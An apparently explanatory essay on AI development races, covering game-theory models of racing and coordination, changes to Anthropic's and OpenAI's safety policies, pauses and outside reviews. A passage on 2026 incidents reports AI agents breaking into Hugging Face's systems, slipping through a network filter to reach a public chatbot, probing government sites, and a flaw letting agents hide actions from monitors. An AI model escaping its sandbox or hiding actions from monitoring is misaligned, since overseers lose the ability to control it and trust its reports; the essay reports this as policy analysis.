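Gan assumes the 75 percent chance of catastrophe and the 18-month takeoff. Both figures come from the AI Futures Project, which offered them "for the sake of example" when explaining how a limit on risk might work. The three companies in Gan's model come from the same example, as does the 40 percent chance of catastrophe under strict regulation, which Gan uses to work out how quickly safety research reduces risk.

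The 50 percent research share under racing is also an assumption. Gan derives most of the contest's strength from it by calculating how strongly the prize must reward speed for developers to choose that share. The model therefore can't be evidence that developers will race this hard. It shows that if they did, impatience and the externality would be far too weak to explain it without a contest.

If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent, a common rule lowers it to 3.8 percent, so coordination offers much less benefit. On average, the contest then accounts for 44 percent of the gap, down from 65 percent.

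For some inputs, no contest of any strength would make developers choose a 50 percent research share:

- The takeoff at full speed is shorter than about 13 months.
- The chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 11.8 percent.
- A 12-month pause at the start would leave the chance of catastrophe above about 49 percent.
- More than about 79 percent of the hazard comes from having systems in use, and the rest from training stronger ones.

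Developers still race when the takeoff is short or the risk of catastrophe is low, but the reasons change. A short takeoff puts the same risk into fewer months, so developers avoid more danger by hurrying through each stage. With a nine-month takeoff, a developer whose rivals spent 50 percent on research would do better to almost stop or to go as fast as it could. If the contest keeps its baseline strength, all three developers go as fast as they can. When the risk of catastrophe is low, impatience and the externality are enough to push developers past 50 percent without any contest.

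The low-risk case may be the most important. Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers' median estimates of the danger were 5 to 10 percent, below the 11.8 percent limit. Those estimates don't assume a full-speed takeoff, which should be more dangerous than the average future. Still, someone who thinks the danger is around 10 percent has little reason to accept the baseline's explanation for why developers hurry.

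### More competitors

In Gan's model, two racing developers put 11 percent of their computing power into research and face a 53 percent chance of catastrophe. Three developers put in 50 percent and face a 75 percent chance. Four or five put in everything except the 5 percent fixed for safety, and the chance rises to 81 percent. More rivals strengthen the incentive to speed up because a faster developer can take from each rival's chance of winning the prize.

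These figures are based on the assumption that the total hazard at a given pace doesn't depend on the number of developers. If each new developer instead adds its own hazard, those already racing may slow down a little, but the total risk still rises in every case Gan calculated, from one developer to five.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues agree that splitting an industry into more firms makes it faster and more dangerous, even if its total resources stay the same. They also find that above a critical number, firms keep racing even though reaching general AI has a negative expected value for them.

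A made-up example shows how that could be rational. Suppose winning is worth $100 billion if no disaster follows, a disaster costs each company $200 billion, and there is a 40 percent chance that whoever wins causes one. The winner loses $20 billion on average. A company that stays out while a rival wins loses $80 billion on average, because it faces the same risk of disaster with no chance of the prize. Each company would therefore rather build the AI than let a rival build it, even though all of them would be better off if no one did.

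A race could explain why some executives warn about AI, ask for regulation and keep building it. They would benefit from a rule that slowed every firm, but not from slowing down alone. This doesn't show that any particular executive is sincere, since a company might also ask for regulation because it would hurt smaller rivals.

Investors usually have more reason to wait when a mistake would cost more. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) shows how a race can cancel that effect. If a disaster would hurt every developer equally no matter who caused it, its size doesn't affect whether moving first is better than moving second, so a larger disaster gives no one more reason to wait. In Gan's model, the danger still holds developers back somewhat, because one that slows down makes the whole industry somewhat safer. The models differ on whether one company's caution prevents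 a disaster or just leaves it for someone else to cause. If one of two developers is much more careful than the other, the answer could depend on which one slows down.

### Cheaper computing power

A government might hope to slow a race by making computing power more expensive. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, find that this could make AI either safer or more dangerous. Each developer in their model buys computing power and divides it between performance and safety:

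performance: p = B × X_p^β

safety: s = A × X_s^α × p^(−θ)

X_p and X_s are the amounts of computing power used for performance and safety. A and B measure how productive each kind of work is, and α and β measure how quickly performance and safety improve with more computing power. Safety, s, is the odds against a disaster, so s = 4 means an 80 percent chance of avoiding one. The number θ measures how much harder a system becomes to make safe as its performance improves. It represents the alignment tax, which is what a developer gives up in cost, speed or performance to make a system safer.

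Suppose α and β are both 0.5, the odds of avoiding disaster start at 4 to 1, and a developer buys four times as much computing power for both safety and performance. The extra safety work doubles the odds to 8 to 1, but performance also doubles, which lowers them again. If θ is 0.5, the odds end up at about 5.7 to 1, so the AI is safer than before. If θ is 2, they fall to 2 to 1, and the chance of avoiding disaster drops from 80 to 67 percent. The threshold is θ = α/β, which is 1 here. Among identical rivals, a higher price for computing power makes AI safer only when θ is above that threshold.

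Jensen and colleagues also consider subsidies, which in their model make all of a developer's computing power cheaper, not just the part it uses for safety. A very large subsidy to one developer can make a disaster as unlikely as the government wants. Its rivals can no longer compete, so it can stop worrying about performance and spend on safety, like a team with a big lead in Armstrong and colleagues' model. A small subsidy can do harm, because it leads developers to spend more on performance without giving any of them a secure lead.

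The benefit of a large subsidy depends on developers wanting performance only to win. If they also want powerful AI sooner for its own sake, they will spend some of the money on speed. Hostile rivals could also undermine the benefit. *Safety Not Guaranteed* models competition between states. In the model, a state that has fallen behind does not use a risky technology before catching up if it is only moderately hostile or not very capable. A government that created one dominant developer would be relying on the other developers to show the same restraint.

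Giving the subsidy to the most careful developer can reduce overall safety. If that developer is only somewhat more careful than its rivals, they may cut corners to keep up, and its extra caution may not make up for the precautions they drop. Subsidizing it is reliably better than subsidizing a rival only when the rival thinks safety is very easy and when only the winner's AI can cause a disaster. Jensen and colleagues checked these results by computer for many combinations of values but did not prove them in general.

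Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that more resources can make a race safer or more dangerous, but in their analysis the effect depends on the number of firms, not on the technology as in Jensen and colleagues' analysis. More resources always speed up general AI. According to UChicago Harris, they may also make it safer when there are few competitors, because firms can then spend on both safety and speed. To combine the two results, a government would need to know how concentrated the industry is and how much harder stronger systems are to make safe.

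θ is the harder of these to measure. Jensen and colleagues suggest that it could be low or even negative for driverless cars, since few people would buy one that was fast but unsafe. They also cite a 2022 experiment in which language models trained to be harmless improved with size about as well as models trained to be helpful. That is encouraging for chatbots, but a model that politely refuses dangerous requests may still be hard to control once it works as an agent for days at a time.

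## When would rivals slow down together?

At the World Economic Forum's January 2026 meeting in Davos, two of the people competing to build general AI said they would rather go more slowly. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said a slightly slower pace might give society time to get AI right. Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, who expects powerful AI sooner, said he wished Hassabis's longer timeline were correct. *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world’s too busy to help*, from the newsletter Transformer, reports that when someone in another session asked Hassabis whether he would advocate a pause if every company and country joined in, he answered, "I think so."

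Neither Amodei nor Hassabis offered to slow down alone. In the World Economic Forum's transcript, Amodei says the obstacle is "geopolitical adversaries", with whom an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. He was confident that he and Hassabis could work out the competition between their own companies. The publication Transformer credits Amodei with saying that a slower pace would be "better for the world", but the transcript, which speech-recognition software produced, attributes that line to Hassabis.

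Transformer calls the situation a prisoner's dilemma, because each executive would prefer to slow down but none will do it alone. That description also fits a coordination problem, which is much easier to solve.

Suppose companies A and B each choose whether to slow down or race. If both slow down, each earns 10. If one races alone, it earns 14 and the other earns 6. If both race, each earns 11, because better AI brings in more customers. But if anyone races, there is some chance of a disaster that leaves both companies with nothing. With a 10 percent chance of disaster, the average payoffs are as follows, with A's first:

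| 10% risk | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows down | 10, 10 | 5.4, 12.6 |
| A races | 12.6, 5.4 | 9.9, 9.9 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Each company earns more by racing whatever the other does, yet both would earn more if they slowed down together. A promise by one company to slow down doesn't help, because the other would still rather race. They need a way to punish whoever breaks the agreement.

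With a 40 percent chance of disaster, the same companies have a coordination problem:

| 40% risk | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows down | 10, 10 | 3.6, 8.4 |
| A races | 8.4, 3.6 | 6.6, 6.6 |

Now each company does best by doing what the other does. A will race if it expects B to race, but it will slow down if it is sure that B will too. In this example, the switch happens at a risk of about 29 percent. Below about 9 percent, both companies earn more by racing together, so they have no reason to want an agreement.

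In both games, the companies would rather slow down together than race together, so we can't tell from the Davos statements which game they are in. A more informative question for Hassabis would be whether he would keep going if every rival had already stopped.

### Stopping when the rival can see it

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) shows how a race can change from a dilemma into a coordination problem as the technology advances. In the paper's model, two firms develop AI at the same speed, and each can stop permanently at any time. A firm's profit rises with its own level of technology and falls with its rival's. Development carries a risk of a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits, and the hazard rate depends only on the leader's level of technology. Once both firms have stopped, the risk ends and they keep earning from what they have built.

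Let π be a firm's yearly profit, λ(t) the hazard rate at level t, and x the firm's own level. When both firms are at level t, a firm would go on, even if its rival stopped there, as long as:

∂ log π / ∂x > λ(t)

The left side is the proportional gain in profit from one more step. If a step that takes a month would raise all future profits by 3 percent and carries a 2 percent chance of ending them, the firm takes it. The discount rate doesn't appear, because the gain and the loss apply to the same stream of future profits. In Gan's model, by contrast, impatience is one reason to hurry.

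In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, the firms compete for shares of a market. Each year of development makes a firm's part of the market 30 percent more valuable, and getting ahead of a level rival increases its share at a rate of 50 percent a year. The total gain is therefore 80 percent. The hazard rate starts at 20 percent a year and grows:

λ(t) = 0.2 × e^(0.4t)

It reaches 80 percent when t = ln(4)/0.4, or about 3.5 years. But if the firms advance together, neither gains share, so they gain only 30 percent a year from continuing. Both would be better off stopping after about one year.

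| | Gain from going on | Stopping point | Chance of disaster by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both firms bound by an agreement | 30% | 1.0 years | 22% |
| One firm whose rival never advances | 43% | 1.9 years | 44% |
| Two level firms | 80% | 3.5 years | 78% |

If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, the technology always ends up somewhere between the last two stopping points. With these numbers, Fudenberg and Koh find an equilibrium (neither firm could do better by changing only its own plan) in which both firms stop together at 3.5 years. If market share depended much more strongly on small leads, one firm would stop earlier and the other would continue a little longer.

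The race can't go past 3.5 years because a firm left on its own at that point would want to stop. So each firm knows that if it stops, its rival will see this and stop too. The technology can't end up below the monopolist's stopping point, because in the model a more advanced rival never weakens a firm's incentive to improve its own technology.

Between one year and 3.5 years, the firms are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which both would gain if both stopped, but each would continue if the other stopped. After 3.5 years, they have a coordination problem. Being able to watch each other completely solves the coordination problem but doesn't help with the dilemma, and in this example most of the danger comes before the race ends.

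### Slow news

Fudenberg and Koh next suppose that a firm learns of its rival's stop only after a random delay. During the delay, the firm that stopped loses customers and is still exposed to the danger its rival creates. If the delay is long enough, neither firm wants to stop first, and racing until disaster becomes one equilibrium, though in another the firms might both stop.

Their example for this case has a constant hazard rate λ. Profits rise at rate α with a firm's own progress and fall at rate β with its rival's, and r is the discount rate. Racing forever can sustain itself if the average delay is longer than:

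(λ − α + β) / (rα)

With the paper's values of λ = 1, α = 0.5, β = 0.25 and r = 0.1, that is 15 years. Even if the hazard were barely above the 50 percent gain from going on, it would be five years. It is hard to imagine a frontier developer stopping for five years without its rivals noticing, especially since it would want them to know. Slow news alone therefore looks like a weak explanation for a race that never ends.

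Shorter delays in learning what a rival is doing still do some harm. Each firm would like to be the second to stop, so both wait for the other to go first. When the delay is short, the advantage of being second is small and the firms soon stop. The extra time they spend racing shrinks roughly in proportion to the delay.

### Doubts about the rival

A firm may also fear that its rival will never stop, whatever the danger. Fudenberg and Koh call such a firm a "crazy type", and give each firm some belief about how likely its rival is to be rational instead. With the same values as before and an average delay of two years, their formulas give three zones of trust:

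| Chance that the rival is rational | What rational firms do |
|---|---|
| Below 8.7% | They always race until disaster |
| 8.7% to 17% | They may both stop at once or both race forever |
| Above 17% | They become less likely to race forever as trust rises |

If each firm thinks its rival is as likely to be rational as not, the chance that two rational firms race forever is at most about 4 percent. So little trust is enough only because the example assumes a hazard rate of 1, which means a 63 percent chance of disaster in a year. At a hazard rate of 0.6, the middle zone disappears, and firms always race unless each gives its rival at least a 38 percent chance of being rational. Firms need more trust when the danger is smaller because they have less to gain from stopping together.

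Getting news of a rival's actions sooner can make it harder for firms to stop together. Suppose two firms plan to stop on 1 January. If each would need years to find out whether the other had stopped, carrying on until it knew would be too dangerous, and both might as well stop as planned. If each could find out within a year, it would be tempted to carry on until it knew. Each would then wait for the other, and neither would stop. But if the news arrived faster still, a firm could safely stop first, because a rational rival would follow almost immediately.

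With the original values and an 8.3 percent chance that the rival is rational, both firms can stop together if the average delay is more than about 2.3 years. Between seven months and 2.3 years, they always race forever. Below seven months, stopping first becomes worthwhile. In the example, faster news can turn a possible joint stop into a permanent race only when each firm gives its rival roughly a 7 to 12 percent chance of being rational, or about 34 to 42 percent at the lower hazard rate of 0.6. These ranges are narrow, so the result is not a general argument for secrecy.

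Executives have tried to build trust through public statements. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called in September for companies to slow the improvement of their models. According to *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), OpenAI's Sam Altman and SpaceX's Elon Musk both responded favourably. These statements should raise trust only a little, because a company that intended to keep racing would also benefit if its rivals slowed down.

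### Keeping pace with safety

Amodei wants companies to slow down, not stop. He describes a full pause as "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November. Fudenberg and Koh's second paper, *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, is closer to his proposal. In its model, each firm can change its speed at any time, from a complete pause to full speed. A safety threshold rises at a steady rate as researchers learn to control more capable systems, and there is a hazard only while the leading firm is above it. The hazard may grow with the firm's distance above the threshold, and it continues during a pause until safety catches up.

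The firms might race forever, or they might "pace", which means advancing together exactly as fast as safety does. Let g be the speed of safety as a share of a firm's full speed, and let α and β again measure how a firm's own progress and its rival's affect its profits. If the hazard above the threshold is constant, two cutoffs determine what can happen:

lower cutoff: (1 − g)(α − β)

upper cutoff: (1 − g)α

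Suppose α = 0.5, β = 0.25 and safety advances at half of full speed. If both firms switch from pacing to racing, their profits grow faster by 12.5 percentage points a year. Racing is the only equilibrium when the hazard rate is below 12.5 percent a year. Both racing and pacing are equilibria when it is between 12.5 and 25 percent. Racing stops being an equilibrium above 25 percent, because a firm at the threshold would gain by slowing down for a while even if its rival never did.

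When the risk is low, both firms earn more by racing than by slowing down together, so they have no reason to make an agreement. Low risk here includes a hazard rate of 10 percent a year, which most of the public would presumably consider high. Like Gan's common rule, an agreement between these firms would ignore the harm to everyone else. If the firms cared about that harm, the cutoffs would be lower.

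Faster progress in safety also lowers the cutoffs. If safety advanced at 90 percent of full speed, the cutoffs would be 2.5 and 5 percent, because racing would bring much less extra growth. Gan's developers respond to better safety research by hurrying, but unlike the firms in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, they have no completely safe speed.

Between the cutoffs, a firm that slows down alone usually gains nothing. In one of the paper's examples, a firm with a small lead stays at the safety threshold until its rival catches up, then resumes racing. It earns about 1.5 percent less than if it had raced from the start. A company with even a modest concern for the public might accept that small loss, but its slowdown would make the world safer only until the rival caught up.

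In the equilibrium where firms pace their development, the leader must give up its lead by waiting while the follower develops at full speed. They adopt a common pace once they are level. If safety is too far behind, the leader refuses to wait. By contrast, Amodei writes that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Karpf points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed this. Rivals could reasonably ask whether a common speed limit would keep them behind, and might refuse one that did.

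### Hidden models

AI companies often use a model internally before they release it. To study this, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* adds a delay during which a new model is hidden from rivals, earns no profits and creates no danger. A firm that has agreed to slow down can use the delay to race in secret. By the time its rival notices and starts racing too, the first firm has a lead it will keep.

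With the same values as before and a discount rate of 30 percent, firms can sustain pacing at a hazard rate of 20 percent if the delay is under about 4.5 years. At 15 percent the limit is 1.2 years, and at 13 percent it is less than three months. Hidden models are therefore a serious obstacle mainly when the risk is just high enough for firms to want an agreement. Firms won't pace at a hazard rate below the lower cutoff, even with complete openness, and they can sustain pacing despite any delay once the rate is above the upper cutoff.

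Transparency never does harm here, though it can in *Racing to Ruin*. There, a firm can't undo its decision to stop, so it has a reason to wait for news that its rival has stopped first. Here, firms that are already pacing can always speed up again, and the news they need is that a rival has broken the agreement. Both kinds of news differ from the knowledge of rivals' capabilities that could make teams less careful in Armstrong and colleagues' model, where teams choose their precautions once and can't respond to each other.

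Outside evaluators who work inside a company could shorten the delay. Amodei made this the first step of his plan and committed Anthropic to it without waiting for other companies. By November, Anthropic had begun working with such evaluators. Working with them is better evidence of good faith than a statement of support, because they could expose a company that raced in secret.

### Where the assumptions matter

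Both papers study two firms. Fudenberg and Koh note that their upper bound on the race also holds for more firms, because each can stop, knowing that the others will see it and follow in turn. But one firm that keeps racing would be enough for the danger to remain, and it is harder to trust every rival to stop when there are more of them. If a firm thinks each rival is 90 percent likely to stop when it should, and their decisions are independent, it can be only 66 percent confident that four rivals will all stop.

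The firms in these models also treat a disaster only as the end of their profits. Amodei said at Davos that Anthropic's revenue had grown from $100 million in 2023 to $10 billion in 2025, or tenfold a year. If further progress multiplied profits at the same rate, a firm following the stopping condition in *Racing to Ruin* would continue until the chance of disaster within a year reached 90 percent. Much of that growth probably came from customers adopting AI that already existed, and it can't continue for long, but the calculation shows how much danger a firm could accept if it cared only about profit. Executives who also want to live would stop much sooner. But the risk of a disaster that killed many people and left the AI companies in business would restrain the firms less than the models suggest.

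In *Racing to Ruin*, stopping ends the danger. That may suit the risk that an AI system escapes during training, but agents already in use could still escape after development stops. If the danger lasts, a firm compares its gain from one more step with:

λ′ / (r + λ)

Here λ′ is how fast the hazard is rising. A firm facing a high but steady hazard has no reason to stop, because stopping would not make it safer. Raising the hazard equally at every level even prolongs the race, since firms that expect to lose everything soon have little left to protect. In the market-share example, this expression never exceeds 0.4, while a firm gains 0.8 from getting ahead of a rival that is level with it, so it would want to continue however high the danger, even if its rival had just stopped.

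Real companies can also restart after they stop. Fudenberg and Koh write that their upper bound does not hold in that case, because a threat to resume racing can keep rivals going past it. The same threat can also support a much earlier stop if each firm knows that breaking the agreement would restart the race. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a threat to race forever after any violation is enough to sustain pacing if both firms prefer pacing to racing and the hazard is low enough for the threat to be believable.

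### When firms disagree about the risk

Firms in both papers know the hazard and agree on it. Suppose instead that in the market-share example one firm believes the hazard starts at 20 percent a year and the other believes it starts at 10 percent, with both expecting it to grow at the same rate. The worried firm would stop at 3.5 years if its rival did too. The optimistic firm would not want to stop until 5.2 years if it stayed level with its rival. If the worried firm stopped at 3.5 years anyway, the optimistic firm would see this and continue to about 4.4 years, taking customers and endangering both firms.

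To the worried firm, an optimistic rival behaves much like the irrational rival in *Racing to Ruin*. Evidence about the danger could help, because the optimist would stop earlier if it changed its mind. The firms already see each other's actions perfectly, so more transparency would make no difference.

Companies may also disagree about who is dangerous. Amodei argues that the size of the risk depends on developers' choices, and that the right choices can make it very small. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts that good practice and moderate caution can make the risk from superintelligence that small, and argues that Anthropic's own racing leads others to race. Even if Amodei is right about careful developers, his view gives every company that considers itself careful a reason to stay ahead of the rest.

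In the two-company example, suppose each company believes that the risk is 10 percent if it leads and 40 percent if its rival does. If both race, each expects to lead half the time. Company A expects 12.6 from racing alone, 10 if both slow down, 8.3 if both race and 3.6 if only B races. Racing is better for A whatever B does, and B reasons the same way. If the true risk is 40 percent whoever leads, the companies are in a prisoner's dilemma only because each underestimates the risk when it leads. If both were convinced of the true figure, they would instead have a coordination problem, which they could solve by assuring each other that they will slow down.

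## Do AI companies give up safety under competitive pressure?

A company that is willing to slow down only if its rivals do too has good reason not to promise to slow down alone. Anthropic made such a promise in September 2023, in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, and withdrew it in February 2026, citing competition. All versions of the policy are public, so the weakening of this safety commitment is unusually well documented.

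### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's original policy defined levels of AI capability and the protections needed at each one. If a model was about to reach a level before the protections were ready, Anthropic would pause development and deployment. No AI company had published a framework like this before. Eleven others have since adopted similar ones, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund on the blog of the research group GovAI.

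Anthropic's promise always had an escape clause. In 2023 the clause covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. Anthropic widened it in the second version, in October 2024. The company could now lower its protections without such an emergency if another developer passed one of Anthropic's capability thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protections.

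Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, no longer contains the promise. The main reason Anthropic gives is a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others carried on with weak protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic said this had not happened yet but looked likely enough to prepare for, so it dropped the promise in anticipation of competitive pressure.

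Anthropic also had other reasons for changing its policy. Under the old version, admitting that a model had reached a higher level could trigger very expensive protections or a pause, which gave the company an incentive not to admit it. Holden Karnofsky, who had argued for tools over agents in 2012, led the work on version 3.0. He claims that no one can yet meet the strictest security standards. Competition is part of even this seemingly technical reason, because a company without rivals could wait until the standards became achievable.

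Anthropic kept its existing protections, which include filters on dangerous requests, access controls and security against theft, but it weakened its commitments about future models. For example, it now only recommends that the industry as a whole adopt security strong enough to stop a hostile state from stealing a model. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic used to start with strong protections and could lower them if rivals did not match them, but it now starts with weaker ones and will strengthen them if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead.

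Williams and Freund disliked the change at first. The promise had made it embarrassing to release a model without adequate protections, and a pause would have been a credible sign that Anthropic thought the danger was serious. They don't expect the same reaction if the company instead reports that the risk is too high and releases the model anyway. They also fault Anthropic for letting people think the promise was firmer than it was, and worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. They argue that Anthropic's own logic implies it should campaign harder for regulation, and that it could have made more promises that don't depend on what rivals do, such as a minimum budget for safety.

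They came to a more favourable view partly because they had never expected Anthropic to pause. They thought it would probably have used the escape clause, which would have given it a reason to play down the danger its own models added. They would rather it was open about this. Anthropic must also now publish a Risk Report every three to six months, explaining why it thinks continuing is justified. The reports cover some models it uses only internally. However, Anthropic sets its own safety goals and mostly judges its own progress.

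I think the promise was worth somewhat more than this suggests. Even a company that was likely to break it would have had to do so publicly, over a particular model, and might have taken extra precautions to avoid that.

### When Anthropic would still wait

In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, the company lists what it will do in three situations involving competitors:

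| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model, and clearly no competitor will have one soon | Delay as needed until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and delay as needed until it can |
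| A competitor has a much better protection that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

A "highly capable" model is one that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic also counts the threshold as met if it observes or expects a doubling in the pace of AI progress that plausibly comes largely from automated research. The company said in an amended securities filing on 10 November 2026 that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models, so the first two situations are no longer remote.

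The first commitment applies only while Anthropic has a lead. If Anthropic were six months ahead and needed nine months to make a model safe, it would have to wait for up to six months and could then proceed with the safety work unfinished. The leader in Armstrong and colleagues' model behaves the same way, because a team can be only as cautious as its lead allows.

The second commitment applies only if all the relevant competitors are careful. If three of four rivals had strong protections and the fourth did not, Anthropic would have no obligation to delay. Anthropic described this situation when it dropped its promise to pause, and it is also the situation in which a commitment to wait would hurt it most. Since April, Anthropic has stated in the policy that it may pause in other situations too, and it now writes that it "would strongly consider" doing so, which leaves the decision to its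 judgment at the time.

### OpenAI's clause on rivals

OpenAI has a similar clause in its Preparedness Framework, the document it uses to decide whether a model is too dangerous to release. In the April 2025 wording, OpenAI "may adjust" its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI promises to keep its safeguards at "a level more protective" than the other developer's. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism.

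The test of overall risk is weaker than it looks if several companies use it. Suppose a careless rival's system creates a 10 percent chance of a disaster, and weaker safeguards at any other company would add an independent 1 percent chance. Each company could reasonably call its own contribution small, but if ten of them relaxed their safeguards, the total chance would rise to about 19 percent. Staying slightly safer than the least careful company doesn't help much either, because that standard falls whenever that company becomes less careful.

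The requirement to acknowledge an adjustment is still useful, because if OpenAI ever used the clause as written, the public would have a dated admission that it had changed its safeguards in response to a rival's conduct. Anthropic's policy now produces less evidence of this kind, because a company that starts with weaker commitments has no change to announce if it doesn't strengthen them.

In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still described the framework as the foundation of how it manages the most serious risks. By August it was rewriting the framework because its models were reaching thresholds it had mostly written in 2023.

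### Pauses and restricted releases

OpenAI has also stopped work without waiting for its rivals. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company paused two weeks of reinforcement learning meant to prepare models for release, and put its largest planned run on hold. OpenAI had concluded that its upcoming model, Astra, might have reached a critical level of hacking ability, and another unreleased model had broken into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI gave these details on 18 August, but *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) dates the first pause to July.

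The next pause was broader. On 20 September, an agent in training that should have had access only to a stored copy of the web found a gap in OpenAI's network filter and reached a public chatbot. According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), OpenAI stopped that training run and then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It said publicly that it would resume only when confident in additional safeguards, and that it expected to pause again. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the company had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, fixed the flaws they found, and barred internet access. Training resumed on 1 October.

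These pauses are good evidence that a leading company will sometimes stop alone, but they were short. In Gan's model, a month's delay reduces a racing developer's expected payoff by 2.75 percent, so an 11-day delay would reduce it by about 1 percent. Both pauses followed embarrassing incidents, at a time when lawmakers were pressing AI companies to slow down, and OpenAI had its own reasons to want agents that stayed inside its network. It is much less clear how OpenAI would behave if a problem took a year to fix and rivals were close behind.

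OpenAI has also accepted a continuing loss of computing power to safety monitoring. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company's new monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing power a job needs. The system checks every token a model produces and aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. OpenAI now requires it for reinforcement learning on its most capable models. With 20 percent overhead, the same chips do about 83 percent as much work. If computing power doubles every six months, as Gan assumes, the company would take about seven weeks to make up the difference. The loss is substantial, but probably not enough to decide a race between AI companies.

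Some companies have also held back products. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted its Mythos Preview model to selected organisations because it was much better at hacking than earlier models. Those organisations could use it to secure their software. In June Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. Epoch AI, in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), judged the original model's ability to exploit software flaws to be about seven months ahead of the trend. Anthropic therefore gave up sales when it had a lead, which is when the race models predict that caution puts a company at the least disadvantage. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published in September, rated Astra as the company's first model with critical hacking ability and required stronger safeguards for it.

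### What outsiders can measure

The best evidence would be several years of records showing how much each company spends on safety and how long it tests each model, but companies publish very little of this. According to Axios, OpenAI is devoting more computing power to understanding how its systems reason and act. That alone doesn't show that safety is getting a larger share of the company's computing power. If a company doubled its computing power for safety while its total tripled, safety's share would fall by a third.

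In October 2024, Anthropic extended the maximum time between full assessments of its models from three months to six, explaining that the shorter schedule had led its teams to test often instead of thoroughly. That may be right, but a company that simply wanted to move faster could have made the same change and given the same reason.

Outside reviewers can judge the quality of protections more directly. Reuters reports that METR and Redwood Research, two groups that evaluate AI safety, found several vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review in 2026. One vulnerability could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the reviewers it had patched all the vulnerabilities affecting safeguards in use, but the reviewers had not checked the fixes.

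METR also reviewed Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe from misalignment as of July 2026. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) tentatively agreed, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to do much harm. It called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Neither review found that a company's safety work was getting worse, or that competition caused the weaknesses. But both suggest that companies were running powerful agents with protections in which outside experts could find flaws fairly quickly.

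### What departing staff say

Several insiders have been harsher. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. By early October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also left, calling the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it is strengthening its controls and slows down when it needs to, according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026).

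Robinson's account deserves particular attention because someone in that job would have seen how safety findings affected releases. However, staff who are satisfied with their company's caution have no reason to resign over it, so resignations are a one-sided sample. A broken culture could also come from bad management or rapid growth. Coxon had just left only one of the two companies that the warning covers.

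OpenAI also fired three safety researchers in October for what it called a breach of trust. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the researchers accused the company of putting its interests before safety. One of them, Tomek Korbak, said the complaint concerned how he had communicated with METR. OpenAI denies that the firings were about safety concerns. Outsiders can't tell from the public statements which account is right. If staff become more afraid to talk to evaluators, however, the evaluators' reviews will be less reliable.

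### A race between people

Because evidence from the industry is unclear, some researchers have studied racing in experiments. For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited people online and paired them as rival companies. In each round, both players simultaneously chose Safe or Unsafe development. Safe moved a player forward one step and Unsafe one and a half. Choosing Unsafe also earned a player more in that round, 2.4 units instead of 1 if the rival chose Safe, and 2 instead of 0.6 if the rival chose Unsafe.

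The race lasted at least five rounds and nine on average, and players didn't know when it would end. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 units, and tied players split the prize. A winner could then suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent. For example, a winner who chose Unsafe in a third of the rounds, with a maximum risk of 90 percent, faced a 30 percent chance of a setback.

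These rules give a player the following average earnings in a nine-round race:

| Player's choices | Rival's choices | 10% maximum | 60% maximum | 90% maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always Safe | Always Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Unsafe once | Always Safe | 109 | 103 | 99 |
| Always Unsafe | Always Safe | 109 | 49 | 12 |
| Always Unsafe | Always Unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |
| Always Safe | Always Unsafe | 5 | 5 | 5 |

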